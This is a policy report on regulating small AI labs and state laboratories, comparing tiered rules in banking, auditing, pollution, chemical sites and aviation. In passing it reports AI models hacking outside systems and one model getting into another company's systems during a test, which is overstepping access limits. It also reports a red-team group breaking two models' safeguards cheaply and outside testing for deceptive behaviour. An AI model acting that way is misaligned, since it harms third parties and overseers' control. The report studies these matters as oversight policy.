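Mistral complained, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. The complaint is partly right, because one indicator measures whether a company stops people from fine-tuning away a model's safeguards, which no open-weight developer can do reliably. But a company that publishes weights can still write a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral also got an F in those areas.

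The index has other weaknesses. Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns, so the ranking is probably more informative than the harsh grades. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little. It has to take official statements as true, and it cannot see how well companies guard their model weights.

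Z.AI told the institute that it had no published safety framework and had commissioned no outside tests before its latest release. But it also reported a safety centre with at least ten technical staff, an emergency plan with a round-the-clock rota, a live drill within the past year, and a tested ability to roll a model back worldwide within 12 hours. Outsiders cannot check these claims, but if they are all true, Z.AI has much of the accord's first layer and none of the third.

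A published policy can mislead in the other direction too. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to a danger limit. Direct tests reveal more. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the research group FAR.AI attacked the safeguards of four closed models under identical conditions. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but FAR.AI broke those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Gemini's safeguards failed even though Google is one of the world's biggest companies and has a detailed safety framework.

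None of this is direct evidence about the 40-person lab, because the index mostly covers the developers of the most capable models, and even the youngest of these employ far more than 40 people. Small labs may do worse than Mistral, or they may take sensible precautions that nobody has asked them about.

### Pressure to ship and ease of talking

One argument for being stricter with startups is that they have less to lose. Suppose the lab's model has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage, and that the four layers would halve this. The public gains

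0.005 × $500 million = $2.5 million a year,

which is more than the $2 million the layers cost. But the lab cannot lose more than it has. If it would go bankrupt after paying out $30 million, its own expected saving is only

0.005 × $30 million = $150,000 a year.

A purely selfish founder would therefore skip the safeguards, whereas a purely selfish incumbent would buy them if it had to pay for all the damage. It is far from certain that courts would make the incumbent pay when a criminal used its model to do the harm.

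Startups also have more reason to hurry, because one missed release can sink them and their staff often hold shares.

However, bad news is easier to share in a small team. A team of 40 has 780 possible pairs of people, compared with about 12.5 million in a company of 5,000. A small lab also has less to monitor. If customers send it 200,000 requests a day and its filter flags one in 2,000, one person can read the 100 flagged requests in a morning. The same filter would flag a million requests a day at a company that receives 2 billion.

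These arguments address two different tasks, noticing a problem and giving up revenue because of it, and being small helps a company only with the first. Large companies also fail at the second. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. People inside the company had already seen the problem, so better communication alone might not have helped. The founder of the 40-person lab would hear the warning sooner but could ignore it just as easily, because she answers only to a board that she partly controls.

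So the case for outside checks on startups seems stronger the more the danger comes from the decision to release rather than from missed signals. Both arguments rest mostly on reasoning, and nobody appears to have compared how often small and large AI developers overrule their own safety staff.

### Renting the capacity

A startup does not have to employ every specialist it needs. The most established alternative is to use evaluators who work for several developers, as the largest developers already do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that Apollo Research had tested their recent models for deceptive behaviour or related risks, and OpenAI and Meta said they had also used the security company Irregular. A startup that relies on outside evaluators is therefore not neglecting safety by doing so.

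The main difficulty is a shortage of testers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did not directly evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because it lacked the capacity and partly because it prioritized a longer project with the same company. An unknown lab with 40 employees will not get priority. The accord may lengthen the wait, since six very large companies are all hiring auditors in the same month. Anyone who wants startups to use shared evaluators should therefore find a way to reserve some places for them, perhaps funded by a levy on large developers.

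An evaluator may find it easier to stay independent of a small lab than a large one. If it earns a fifth of its income from one large lab, it has a reason to please that lab, but it can afford to lose a customer that pays it $400,000. The small lab still needs someone who can supervise the tests, because contractors can make mistakes. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Irregular was the contractor behind the misconfigured test in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems.

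Government testing also exists, but mainly for big companies. According to the accounting firm EY, CAISI signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers in May 2026 to examine their models before release. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the voluntary review framework of August 2026, and that smaller and open-source labs fear customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models.

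Their complaint makes sense if a government test works as a seal of approval, although companies normally ask for fewer inspections. A test that only incumbents can get gives them an advantage, even if it is voluntary and free. The remedy is for the government to let any developer above a capability limit request the test and to promise an answer within a fixed time. A 30-day review like the framework's would cost the invented lab up to $2.5 million in running expenses if it had nothing else to sell, so a startup needs a shorter deadline or permission to keep serving its older model during the review.

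Testing also takes computing power, which a government could lend. SB 53 sets up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud for AI research, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The law calls for a design, so startups cannot count on using CalCompute yet.

Standard templates are cheaper still, because they save a small lab from inventing its own procedures. They also let auditors compare labs. Deutscher reports that in 2025 the startup AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits, which it wrote with help from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large corporations. Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimum safeguard standard built entirely from defences that developers already use.

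Templates also make empty paperwork easier, because a lab could fill one in in an afternoon. They tend to suit the people who write them, too. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and if nobody from a small company attends, they may well write standards for labs with a checking team of 30. A simple fix would be to add a short section on how a company with fewer than 50 staff can meet each standard.

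Illinois has phased in its requirements, giving large developers until 2028 to arrange their first audits. Phased deadlines could also work for startups when a duty requires them to build up their organization. A new lab might have a year to recruit outside directors and two years to commission a full audit. There seems to be little reason to delay duties meant to catch dangerous products, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, because customers can start misusing the model the day it is released.

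Insurance is the least proven option for harm on this scale, but in principle it directly addresses the problem that a startup has little to lose. If a law required the invented lab to insure itself against $500 million of damage, a fair premium would be $5 million a year without the four layers of safeguards and $2.5 million with them. The lab would save $2.5 million by spending $2 million on the safeguards, so it would choose them out of financial self-interest.

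However, the premium and safeguards together would cost $4.5 million, or 15% of its budget, and some labs would close. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether one thinks potential victims should subsidize startups by bearing their risk. Pricing is a more practical problem, because insurers set prices from past claims and there are hardly any for AI disasters. They might charge far too much, or exclude the worst cases, which would leave the incentive as weak as before. None of the three state laws on frontier models requires such insurance.

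With these services, the lab could arrange the accord's four layers differently. It would keep its three engineers to run the controls, since someone must be on call at night. An outside evaluator, instead of a single checker hired by the lab, would test the controls and send the results directly to the two outside directors, who could stop a release. This would save only $350,000 before the evaluator's extra fee, and might save nothing after it. The advantage is that the evaluator would not work for the founder. This works only if the founder cannot replace the evaluator or the directors after an unwelcome report, so the lab's investors or a regulator would have to approve any change.

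## What happened when other industries set lighter rules for smaller firms

A rule that costs a large company almost nothing can take a noticeable share of a small lab's budget. Other industries have had this problem for decades, and legislators have often responded by giving small firms lighter duties or none. Economists call this tiered regulation and have studied how it affected banks, listed companies, French employers and American factories. Rules for chemical plants and airlines instead assign duties according to danger, and a firm's size mostly affects how it carries them out.

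### The economic case for exemptions

Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, modelled a government that taxes firms for the harm they do to others. Both the firm and the government incur costs when the tax is collected. If these costs are lower for larger firms relative to their size, tiered rules can leave some people better off than uniform rules would and nobody worse off, but only under certain conditions.

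Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, offered a simpler version in 2004. A rule costs each firm a fixed amount F, for example to find out what the law requires, plus an amount c for each unit of the firm's activity. It prevents harm worth b per unit. For a firm of size S, the rule costs more than it is worth if

F + cS > bS, which means S < F ÷ (b − c).

Suppose a rule on factory smoke costs each factory $100,000 a year plus $2 per tonne of output, and prevents $12 of harm per tonne. The net benefit is $10 per tonne before the fixed cost, so a factory must make 10,000 tonnes a year for the rule to break even. A factory that makes 4,000 tonnes would spend $108,000 to prevent $48,000 of harm, so society does better by exempting it.

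Most studies Bradford reviewed found that compliance costs larger firms less per unit. One estimated that US firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee complying with federal regulation in 2000, 60% more than larger firms. Bradford warns against relying on any single study, because the figures often come from companies or agencies with a stake in the result. Small firms can avoid some of the fixed cost of compliance by buying a standard product from a specialist, as many do with pension plans.

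The law professor Richard Pierce objected that small firms cause more than their share of the harm that regulation is meant to prevent. Bradford replied that this lowers the break-even size but does not remove it, because a small enough firm causes almost no harm, however careless it is, but still has to pay the fixed compliance cost F.

That reply works for smoke but not for AI, because a tiny firm can have a very dangerous model. Let H be the expected harm that a rule prevents whatever the firm's size. The condition for an exemption becomes

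F + cS > H + bS.

If H is larger than F, and each unit of activity still brings more benefit than cost, no firm is small enough to exempt. In the earlier example of the 40-person lab, the safeguards cost $2 million a year and prevented $2.5 million of expected damage, so the lab would not qualify for an exemption. If its model were too weak to do serious damage, H would be close to zero and Bradford's case for an exemption would apply again. His economic model therefore supports exempting developers of weak models, and small developers only to the extent that their models are weak.

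Bradford also rejects the popular argument that small firms should be exempt from a rule if it would put them out of business. In his example, a rule would cost each of five small firms 100 and bring benefits of only 90 per firm. But the five could merge at a cost of 50 and comply as one firm for 350. The total cost would then be 400 and the benefits would still be 450, so the rule would be worth having even though no small firm would survive. The cost of merging has to include any loss of competition, and people who worry about a few companies controlling AI would put the cost of that loss very high.

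Exemptions also create problems. The government has to police the boundary, firms have to work out which side they are on, and some will change their behaviour to stay exempt, which is known as a threshold effect. In *Regulation and small business*, a survey for the Australian Treasury, Douglas and Land Pejoska find that tiered rules can increase the net benefit of regulation but discourage small firms from growing. The size of these effects varies a lot between industries.

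### Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, US law set stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide whether to apply the standards to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed raised its own threshold to $100 billion for the stricter standards and for closer supervision. It also eased the standards for banks just above that threshold.

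Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served mainly technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when it crossed the $100 billion threshold for closer supervision. According to the Federal Reserve's own 2023 review of the bank's failure, raising the threshold had delayed this supervision by at least three years. About eight people supervised SVB while it was in the lower tier, and scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020. A new team of 20 took over in 2021, but the rules gave the bank a long transition period, and its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024.

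The bank failed before then. It had put its customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, and the authorities closed the bank.

The review put most of the blame on the bank's directors and managers, and some on the lighter rules and on supervisors who did not see how serious the problems were or were slow to act. Under the old rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023, and it would have had to address the shortfall.

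The lower tier also affected how supervisors saw the bank. SVB looked stable on a standard measure for smaller banks, which compared certain "core" deposits with total assets. But *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that 94% of SVB's deposits were above the insured limit, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money. When the new team found six basic weaknesses in November 2021, staff hesitated to downgrade the bank because it had received a satisfactory rating that July.

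Some people don't accept that the lighter rules mattered. Law360's *A Tale Of 2 SVB Reports* (2023) pointed out that the Fed's review used the rules partly to excuse its own staff. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises many banks, called the review a hurried self-assessment and preferred a later report by the Fed's inspector general.

In 2026 the Fed hired a consulting firm, Starling, to review the 2023 bank failures again because the first review had a short timetable and limited scope, according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*. The Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, presented preliminary findings in September. They were based on three earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026). Bowman said that supervisors knew or should have known about the weaknesses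 by March 2022, and that the lighter rules had not caused their delay in acting. Starling blamed a culture in which examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called this an attempt to rewrite history. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators had already questioned Starling's links to Randal Quarles, who designed the lighter rules. Bowman had voted for those rules. According to 中财网's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), Starling's second report, published on November 30, again found that supervisors knew of serious weaknesses months before the failure, and that the Fed's problems went beyond particular officials or policies. The final report is due in early 2027.

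The two sides are partly answering different questions, since Bowman's claim is about why supervisors acted slowly once they had the evidence. Even if she is right, the 2019 rules still required less of the bank and applied some requirements later. But the old rules would not have saved SVB once the run began, because a bank that loses about 85% of its deposits in two days needs far more than a 9% larger reserve. They would have helped by forcing the bank to change course a year or two earlier. The Fed's review acknowledges that blame for a single event is hard to divide, and notes that under the old rules the bank might have stayed smaller to avoid the strictest requirements.

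SVB is therefore better evidence about rapid growth than about the 2018 law, and some AI developers grow faster than it did. The bank's safeguards did not keep up with its size. McMurray reports in *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?* that one supervisor told Starling that a single person may have been responsible for checking how the bank managed risks from its suppliers.

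The comparison with AI fails in two ways. First, a bank's assets are a reasonable measure of how much damage its failure can do, but an AI developer's revenue is not a reasonable measure of how much damage its models can do. Second, the government could protect SVB's depositors within days by promising to pay them, but it has no comparable remedy once dangerous weights are public.

### Small listed companies and their auditors

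Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires a listed company's managers to assess the internal controls that keep its accounts accurate, and an outside auditor to check those controls. Both requirements took effect in late 2004 for companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outsiders) of at least $75 million. Regulators repeatedly postponed them for smaller companies. Managers of these companies eventually had to make the assessment, but in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the companies from the auditor's check.

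A sharp line like this is useful to researchers because companies just above and just below it should otherwise be similar. Peter Iliev (2010) compared them in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*. In the first year, the duty roughly doubled the audit fees of companies near the line. It also made their reported profits more cautious, which suggests that managers had less room to inflate them. On balance, complying reduced the market value of small companies.

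*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, by Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), found that some exempt companies acted as if they wanted to stay small. They invested less than comparable firms, paid more cash to shareholders, had fewer shares held by outsiders, published more bad news and reported lower earnings. Each of these can hold down the public float. A company might therefore turn down a profitable investment to keep its float low and avoid an audit, and estimates of audit fees would not include that cost.

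Later evidence is less favourable to the exemption. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that it saved small companies about $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of these companies wrongly reported that their controls worked, and then failed to fix them. This cost them an estimated $719 million in earnings, nearly twice the savings. The estimate of lost earnings depends on guessing which companies had undetected problems, so it is rougher than Iliev's comparison.

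The two results can both be right. Iliev measured the duty's cost in its first year, when auditors were checking almost everything. In 2007 the auditors' regulator replaced its standard, instructing them to concentrate on the largest risks and adjust their work to the size of the company, and compliance became cheaper. Some of the first-year cost that seemed to justify an exemption therefore came from a badly designed audit method.

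Section 404 mainly protects shareholders, who can pay less for an unaudited company's shares if they distrust its accounts. A hospital that suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack had no similar chance to negotiate with the developer over the risk. The fall in market value that Iliev found is therefore a fair measure of whether the audit was worthwhile for investors, but a similar fall in an AI developer's value would leave out most of what the public gained from safety rules.

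### French firms with 49 employees

In France, many duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. It has to set up a works council, share profits with its staff, and follow a more demanding procedure to lay off ten or more people. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that more than twice as many manufacturers had 49 employees as had 50.

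Simple arithmetic explains the gap. Suppose each extra employee brings a firm €5,000 a year in profit, and the duties cost €50,000 a year in total. A firm with 49 employees that hires one more loses €45,000. It has to reach

49 + (50,000 ÷ 5,000) = 59

employees before it is as well off as it was at 49, and it gains only beyond that. A firm whose market would support 55 people will stay at 49. These numbers are invented, but the French data show the same pattern, a crowd of firms just below the line and too few just above it.

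Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties that begin at 50 employees cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Their main estimate of the loss was 3.4% of GDP, assuming wages could not fall enough to absorb the cost. The loss was 1.3% if wages could adjust fully, so most of the loss in the main estimate comes from the interaction between the duties and rigid wages rather than from the threshold alone. Some of the crowding of firms just below the threshold may be misreporting, since it is weaker in payroll records than in firms' tax returns.

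The study measured the cost of the duties but not their benefits to employees, so it doesn't show that works councils are a bad idea.

Under a 2019 law, France now delays some of the duties until a firm has stayed above the threshold for five years in a row. A firm that hires a fiftieth person for one busy year no longer takes on all the extra duties, so it has less reason to avoid growing.

AI developers are unlikely to crowd below a revenue threshold in the same way. If a law's full duties cost a developer $5 million a year, a company nearing a $500 million revenue threshold has little reason to limit its sales. But a developer can stay below a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations by planning a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵, and the model will hardly be any weaker. How strongly firms respond to a threshold depends partly on how easily they can change what it measures, and compute is much easier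 to adjust than sales or staff.

### Factories and clean air

Since 1978 the US government has classified each county every year by whether its air meets national standards. Large new plants in counties that fail the standards have to install the cleanest available equipment, almost regardless of cost. Plants in other counties have easier requirements. In both kinds of county, inspectors long gave small plants less attention.

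*Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries* (Becker and Henderson, 2000) uses records of individual plants from 1963 to 1992 in industries such as plastics, wood furniture and organic chemicals. When a county failed the ozone standard, the expected number of new plants in these industries fell there by 26–45%. Activity moved to counties with cleaner air and lighter rules. Bradford reports that Becker and Henderson also found that regulation encouraged the growth of small, relatively dirty plants that escaped it, and kept some old plants in business because the strict rules applied only to new ones.

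A shift like this can undo much of a rule's benefit. Suppose that large plants produce all of an industry's output and 100 tonnes of pollution, and a new rule halves their pollution per unit of output. If nothing moves, pollution falls to 50 tonnes. If 30% of production moves to exempt plants that pollute as much per unit as the large ones used to, the total is

(70 × 0.5) + (30 × 1) = 65 tonnes.

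If the exempt plants are 50% dirtier, the figure is 80 tonnes, and the rule has achieved only 40% of its intended effect.

The move to cleaner counties had some benefit, since the same smoke harmed fewer people because fewer lived there. A regulator could even want this result, although Congress did not write the law mainly to move factories.

The same kind of shift could happen in AI if customers switched from closed models with strict filters to exempt models without them. Some customers would be ordinary users tired of having harmless requests blocked, and others would be criminals. A few small, dirty factories make a region's air slightly worse, and the government can respond over several years, but a single exempt model could be enough to enable severe misuse.

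### Chemical sites

The European Union's rules for dangerous chemical sites are named after Seveso, an Italian town contaminated by dioxin in 1976. The rules have two tiers, based on how much of each dangerous substance a site holds, regardless of how many people the company employs. For chlorine, the lower tier begins at 10 tonnes and the upper tier at 25. For ammonia, they begin at 50 and 200 tonnes.

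A company cannot escape by keeping a little less than the limit of several similar substances, because the rules add up the fractions. With quantities q₁, q₂ and so on, and limits Q₁, Q₂ and so on, the site is in the tier if

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1.

A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below the lower limit for each chemical (10 and 50 tonnes), but it still belongs to the lower tier because 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, which is more than 1.

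Operators in both tiers have to notify the authorities, write a policy for preventing major accidents and take all necessary measures to prevent them. Upper-tier operators, which hold larger quantities of chemicals, also have to submit a detailed safety report and draw up an emergency plan. Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years.

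Threshold effects are less of a worry under this system. A company that keeps 9 tonnes of chlorine to avoid the 10-tonne limit makes its site a little safer, while a French firm that stops growing at 49 employees brings no such benefit. The safety gain is not guaranteed, since smaller stocks may mean more frequent deliveries by road.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program covers any site that has more than a set quantity of a listed substance in one process, for example 2,500 pounds of chlorine. The agency sorts processes into three levels. The lightest is for processes whose worst plausible accident would not reach the public and which have had no accident with serious off-site effects in the past five years. The strictest is mainly for processes in certain industries and those already covered by federal worker safety rules. A company with five employees or a public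 waterworks can be in the strictest level.

In the decade to 2013, the agency counted more than 1,500 accidents at the roughly 12,500 sites in the programme, with nearly 60 deaths. That is about 1.2 accidents a year for every 100 sites. This rate is hard to judge because sites outside the programme did not report accidents in the same way. The EU's reports of major accidents also lack a comparison group. No study appears to have isolated how many accidents either system of tiers prevented. Serious accidents have continued at top-tier sites, including a 2001 explosion at a fertilizer factory in Toulouse that killed about 30 people.

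A hazard trigger also works only if the right hazard is on the list. In April 2013, a fire at a small fertilizer distributor in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders. The company was in the Risk Management Program because of its ammonia. But the explosion came from ammonium nitrate, which the programme did not list, so the company's risk plan did not have to cover it.

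This is the main weakness of the comparison with AI, because nobody can measure a model's ability to help with a cyberattack the way an inspector can weigh chlorine, a chemical whose effects are known. A capability trigger could fail as the list did in Texas if a model passed every test but had a dangerous ability that none of them covered. The rule for adding up fractions may be worth copying, since a model or a group of models could fall just short of several limits at once, but somebody would first have to find a common unit for help with hacking and help with biology.

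### Small aircraft operators

In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to have a safety management system. Under such a system, an airline names someone accountable for safety, looks for hazards and reduces the risks, checks whether the measures work, and trains its staff. This is a management rule, like the one for meat plants.

In April 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to charter and commuter operators, air tour companies and certain manufacturers of aircraft and engines. Many of the charter operators have only a few aircraft. The same four parts apply to all of these companies, but each can scale the work to its size. A large airline might use specialist software and a safety department, while a company with three aircraft might use a spreadsheet and a monthly meeting. If a single pilot does everything, the FAA waives the requirements that make no sense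 for one person, such as a confidential system for employees to report hazards to management.

This is the closest match to keeping a duty constant while varying the method. Existing charter and air tour operators have until May 2027 to comply, so we can't yet judge from accident statistics whether the scaled version works. The airlines' experience is also of little help, because fatal airline accidents were already so rare in the United States that further improvement would be hard to detect.

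Aviation also has advantages that AI lacks. Small operators fly FAA-certified aircraft with FAA-licensed pilots, and they can learn from decades of accident reports. The safety system adds to these protections, whereas a startup that filled in the equivalent spreadsheet for an AI model would have no certified product to start from. An accident at a small charter company can also harm only a limited number of people, which makes some informality in its paperwork easier to accept.

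### Why some tiers cause more trouble than others

| Case | What triggers the heavier duties | Size of the step | What the lighter tier changes | Evidence on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks after 2018 | Assets | Large, followed by years of transition | Removes or delays some requirements | One major failure, with disputed causes |
| US listed companies | Public float | Large | Removes the auditor's check | Avoidance, and mixed estimates of net benefit |
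| French employers | Headcount | Large | Removes several duties | Crowding below the line and lost output |
| US air pollution | Local air quality, and the size and age of the plant | Large | Relaxes equipment requirements | Production moved to less regulated plants |
| EU and US chemical sites | Quantity of dangerous substances | Moderate, in two or three levels | Mostly reduces documentation and planning | Accident counts without a comparison group |
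| US aircraft operators | Type of operation | Small | Mostly simplifies the method | None yet |

The hazard-based tiers in the bottom two rows look better, but partly because their effects are harder to study. Economists can compare thousands of similar firms just above and below a 50-employee threshold. There are too few chemical sites with 9 or 11 tonnes of chlorine, and too few major accidents, for the same kind of study. The hazard-based tiers have lasted, and firms that act to avoid them tend to reduce danger, but it is not proven that these tiers prevent more harm than size-based ones would.

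The choice of trigger explains much of the difference. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary. Bradford suggests that regulators should usually measure size by whatever increases the rule's benefit, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or emissions for a pollution rule. If that is hard to measure, they can use something closely correlated with it. By that standard, assets were a tolerable measure for banks, but headcount and revenue are poor ones for AI developers.

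The evidence on steepness is harder to apply. A large step creates avoidance, so the French solution of a long delay looks attractive. But SVB shows what a delay can do when a firm is growing fast. If a firm triples in two years and continues at that rate, then by the end of a grace period of two and a half years it has grown by a factor of

3^(2.5 ÷ 2) ≈ 3.9.

SVB stopped growing in 2022, but a firm that kept up its earlier pace would be almost four times the threshold size before its first stress test. A five-year delay, as in France, would let it grow more than fifteenfold. A long delay is reasonable for profit-sharing, where the worst result is that some employees wait for their money, but much more dangerous for a test that might reveal that the firm is about to collapse. Several small steps would avoid both problems, provided that the most informative tests come with the first step.

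It also helps to keep the goal and vary only the method, as the FAA did, but the auditing case shows how easily a regulator can misjudge what counts as method. Congress kept the same goal for small companies, whose managers still have to keep accurate accounts and assess their controls, and removed only the outside check. This was formally a change of method, but some managers then reported that broken controls were working. The 2007 standard for auditors is a better precedent for small AI developers because it made the check cheaper and kept an outsider in charge of it.

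## Whether state laboratories should answer to an outside regulator

Safety checks are harder to keep independent when the government owns the developer, because a state lab and its inspectors may share a minister and a budget.

### How governments develop AI

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories and pays contractors, such as universities and groups of companies, to run all but one. National laboratories are due to help build the open-weight Genesis models. Three of the 17 design nuclear weapons, so the department does both open science and secret work.

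The armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for national security uses, but the contracts do not make these companies state labs.

Other governments fund institutes that publish models. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the weights of its Intern models, and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute does the same with its Falcon series. Falcon 180B, from 2023, has 180 billion parameters, and the institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took

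6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is below both the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the limit in the three US state laws.

Shanghai AI Laboratory also published a safety framework, with Concordia AI, in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. It calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled release once a model crosses a yellow line, and for suspending development or release once it crosses a red line. In a companion report, the laboratory tested leading models of the time in seven areas and found none past a red line. Most were past the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out the same for biology and chemistry.

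This is more than some private developers have published, so a state-backed lab can do serious safety work. But the framework is voluntary, and the laboratory both set the limits and ran the tests.

### Which laws apply

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. If a hospital also uses an army laboratory's system, the Act can apply to that civilian use.

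Other state labs are not automatically exempt, because the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities. A government institute that releases a general-purpose model in the EU has much the same duties as a company. But the Act does not cover research and testing before release, so a lab that never releases its model may never come under it.

The EU AI Act lets each member state decide how far to fine its own public authorities over AI systems. EU data protection law gives governments a similar choice, under which Germany exempted most public authorities and Ireland capped their fines at €1 million. For general-purpose models, the European Commission imposes the fines, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That provision has no special rule for public bodies, so a state lab with no sales would face a maximum of €15 million.

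The US state laws cover even less. New York and Illinois regulate only nongovernmental developers. California's SB 53 applies to a "person" who trains a large enough model, without defining the word, and the state's courts are reluctant to count government agencies as persons unless the legislature makes that clear.

States also cannot regulate federal operations without the consent of Congress. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers a federally owned nuclear plant even when a private contractor runs it. The state rule in that case still applied because Congress had consented to it. Without such consent, Illinois probably could not impose its AI audits on Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, even if it deleted the word "nongovernmental" from its law.

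China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public and exempt research institutions that do not offer such services. Özcan and colleagues describe the rules as concerned mostly with issues such as content control and user rights, and less with testing for unexpected abilities.

The largest gap in these laws is powerful models that a government trains and keeps for itself. That gap is partly deliberate, and there are some good reasons for it.

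### Reasons to treat state labs separately

The best reason not to make state laboratories answer to an outside regulator is secrecy. An army that publishes its test results may show an enemy which attacks its model can and cannot carry out, while a company that does so may reveal a trade secret. Every inspector is also another person for foreign spies to approach.

Governments can also point to the controls they already have. Weapons laboratories vet their staff, restrict access to information, and guard their buildings far better than a startup could. A senior official can order all work to stop. A state lab also has no shareholders and does not need to launch a product before its money runs out, so waiting for a test result should be easier.

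These controls do not cover everything. A security clearance assesses whether someone will keep secrets, which has little to do with whether a model is safe. A chain of command can stop a project quickly, but only if the people at the top want to stop it. A lab without a profit motive can still rush. If its director believes that a rival country is about to overtake it, a month's delay may seem to endanger the nation, and that concern is harder to argue against than a missed sales target.

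A state lab also risks less from a disaster than a company does, because it has few customers to lose and governments can often block lawsuits. In 1984 a US judge awarded damages over several cancer cases among people who had lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada. An appeals court overturned the awards in 1987 because US law protects the government from many claims over its policy decisions. Congress created a compensation scheme in 1990, nearly three decades after open-air testing in Nevada ended.

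The disagreement is partly about facts, since public and private organizations sometimes do the same work under the same rules.

### Public and private operators under the same rules

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared how well publicly and privately owned facilities obeyed the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act. They chose power plants, hospitals and water utilities because public and private ones do similar work. They controlled for differences such as facility size, past violations and local incomes.

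| Outcome | Sample | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules in a given year | 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals, 2000–2011 | About 9% more likely |
| Serious, often persistent, clean-air violations | The same plants and hospitals | About 20% more likely |
| Violations of drinking-water health rules | 4,277 utilities serving at least 10,000 people each, 2010–2013 | 14% more |
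| Failures to test the water or report on it properly | The same utilities | 29% more |
| Receiving a fine for a clean-air violation | Plants and hospitals that broke the rules | About 20% less likely |
| Facing formal action for a drinking-water violation | Utilities that broke the rules | 3% less likely, not statistically significant |

The percentages make some gaps sound larger than they are. For both kinds of clean-air violation, the difference was only about one percentage point. The gap in testing and reporting is probably the most relevant to AI, because most AI safety duties require developers to test or report something. Konisky and Teodoro also consider testing and reporting a better sign of how managers behave than health violations, since a utility can break a health limit just because its river is dirty.

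One explanation for the results is that a private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to find the money. A public body that breaks the rules is also less likely to lose business and more likely to get politicians to overrule the regulator. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of legal disputes over its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption from Congress. Regulators who expect to be overruled may not bother to impose a penalty.

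The study has important limits. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large facility in the clean-air data, public ones no longer did significantly worse. Only 15 of the power plants, 49 of the hospitals and 73 of the water utilities were federal. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, which may struggle to pay for a new filter. A national AI laboratory with a favoured project may get money easily, but it would also have more powerful allies. The results are good evidence against assuming that public ownership makes an operator more careful, but they do not show how often a state AI lab would break the rules.

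### Nuclear weapons sites before 1988

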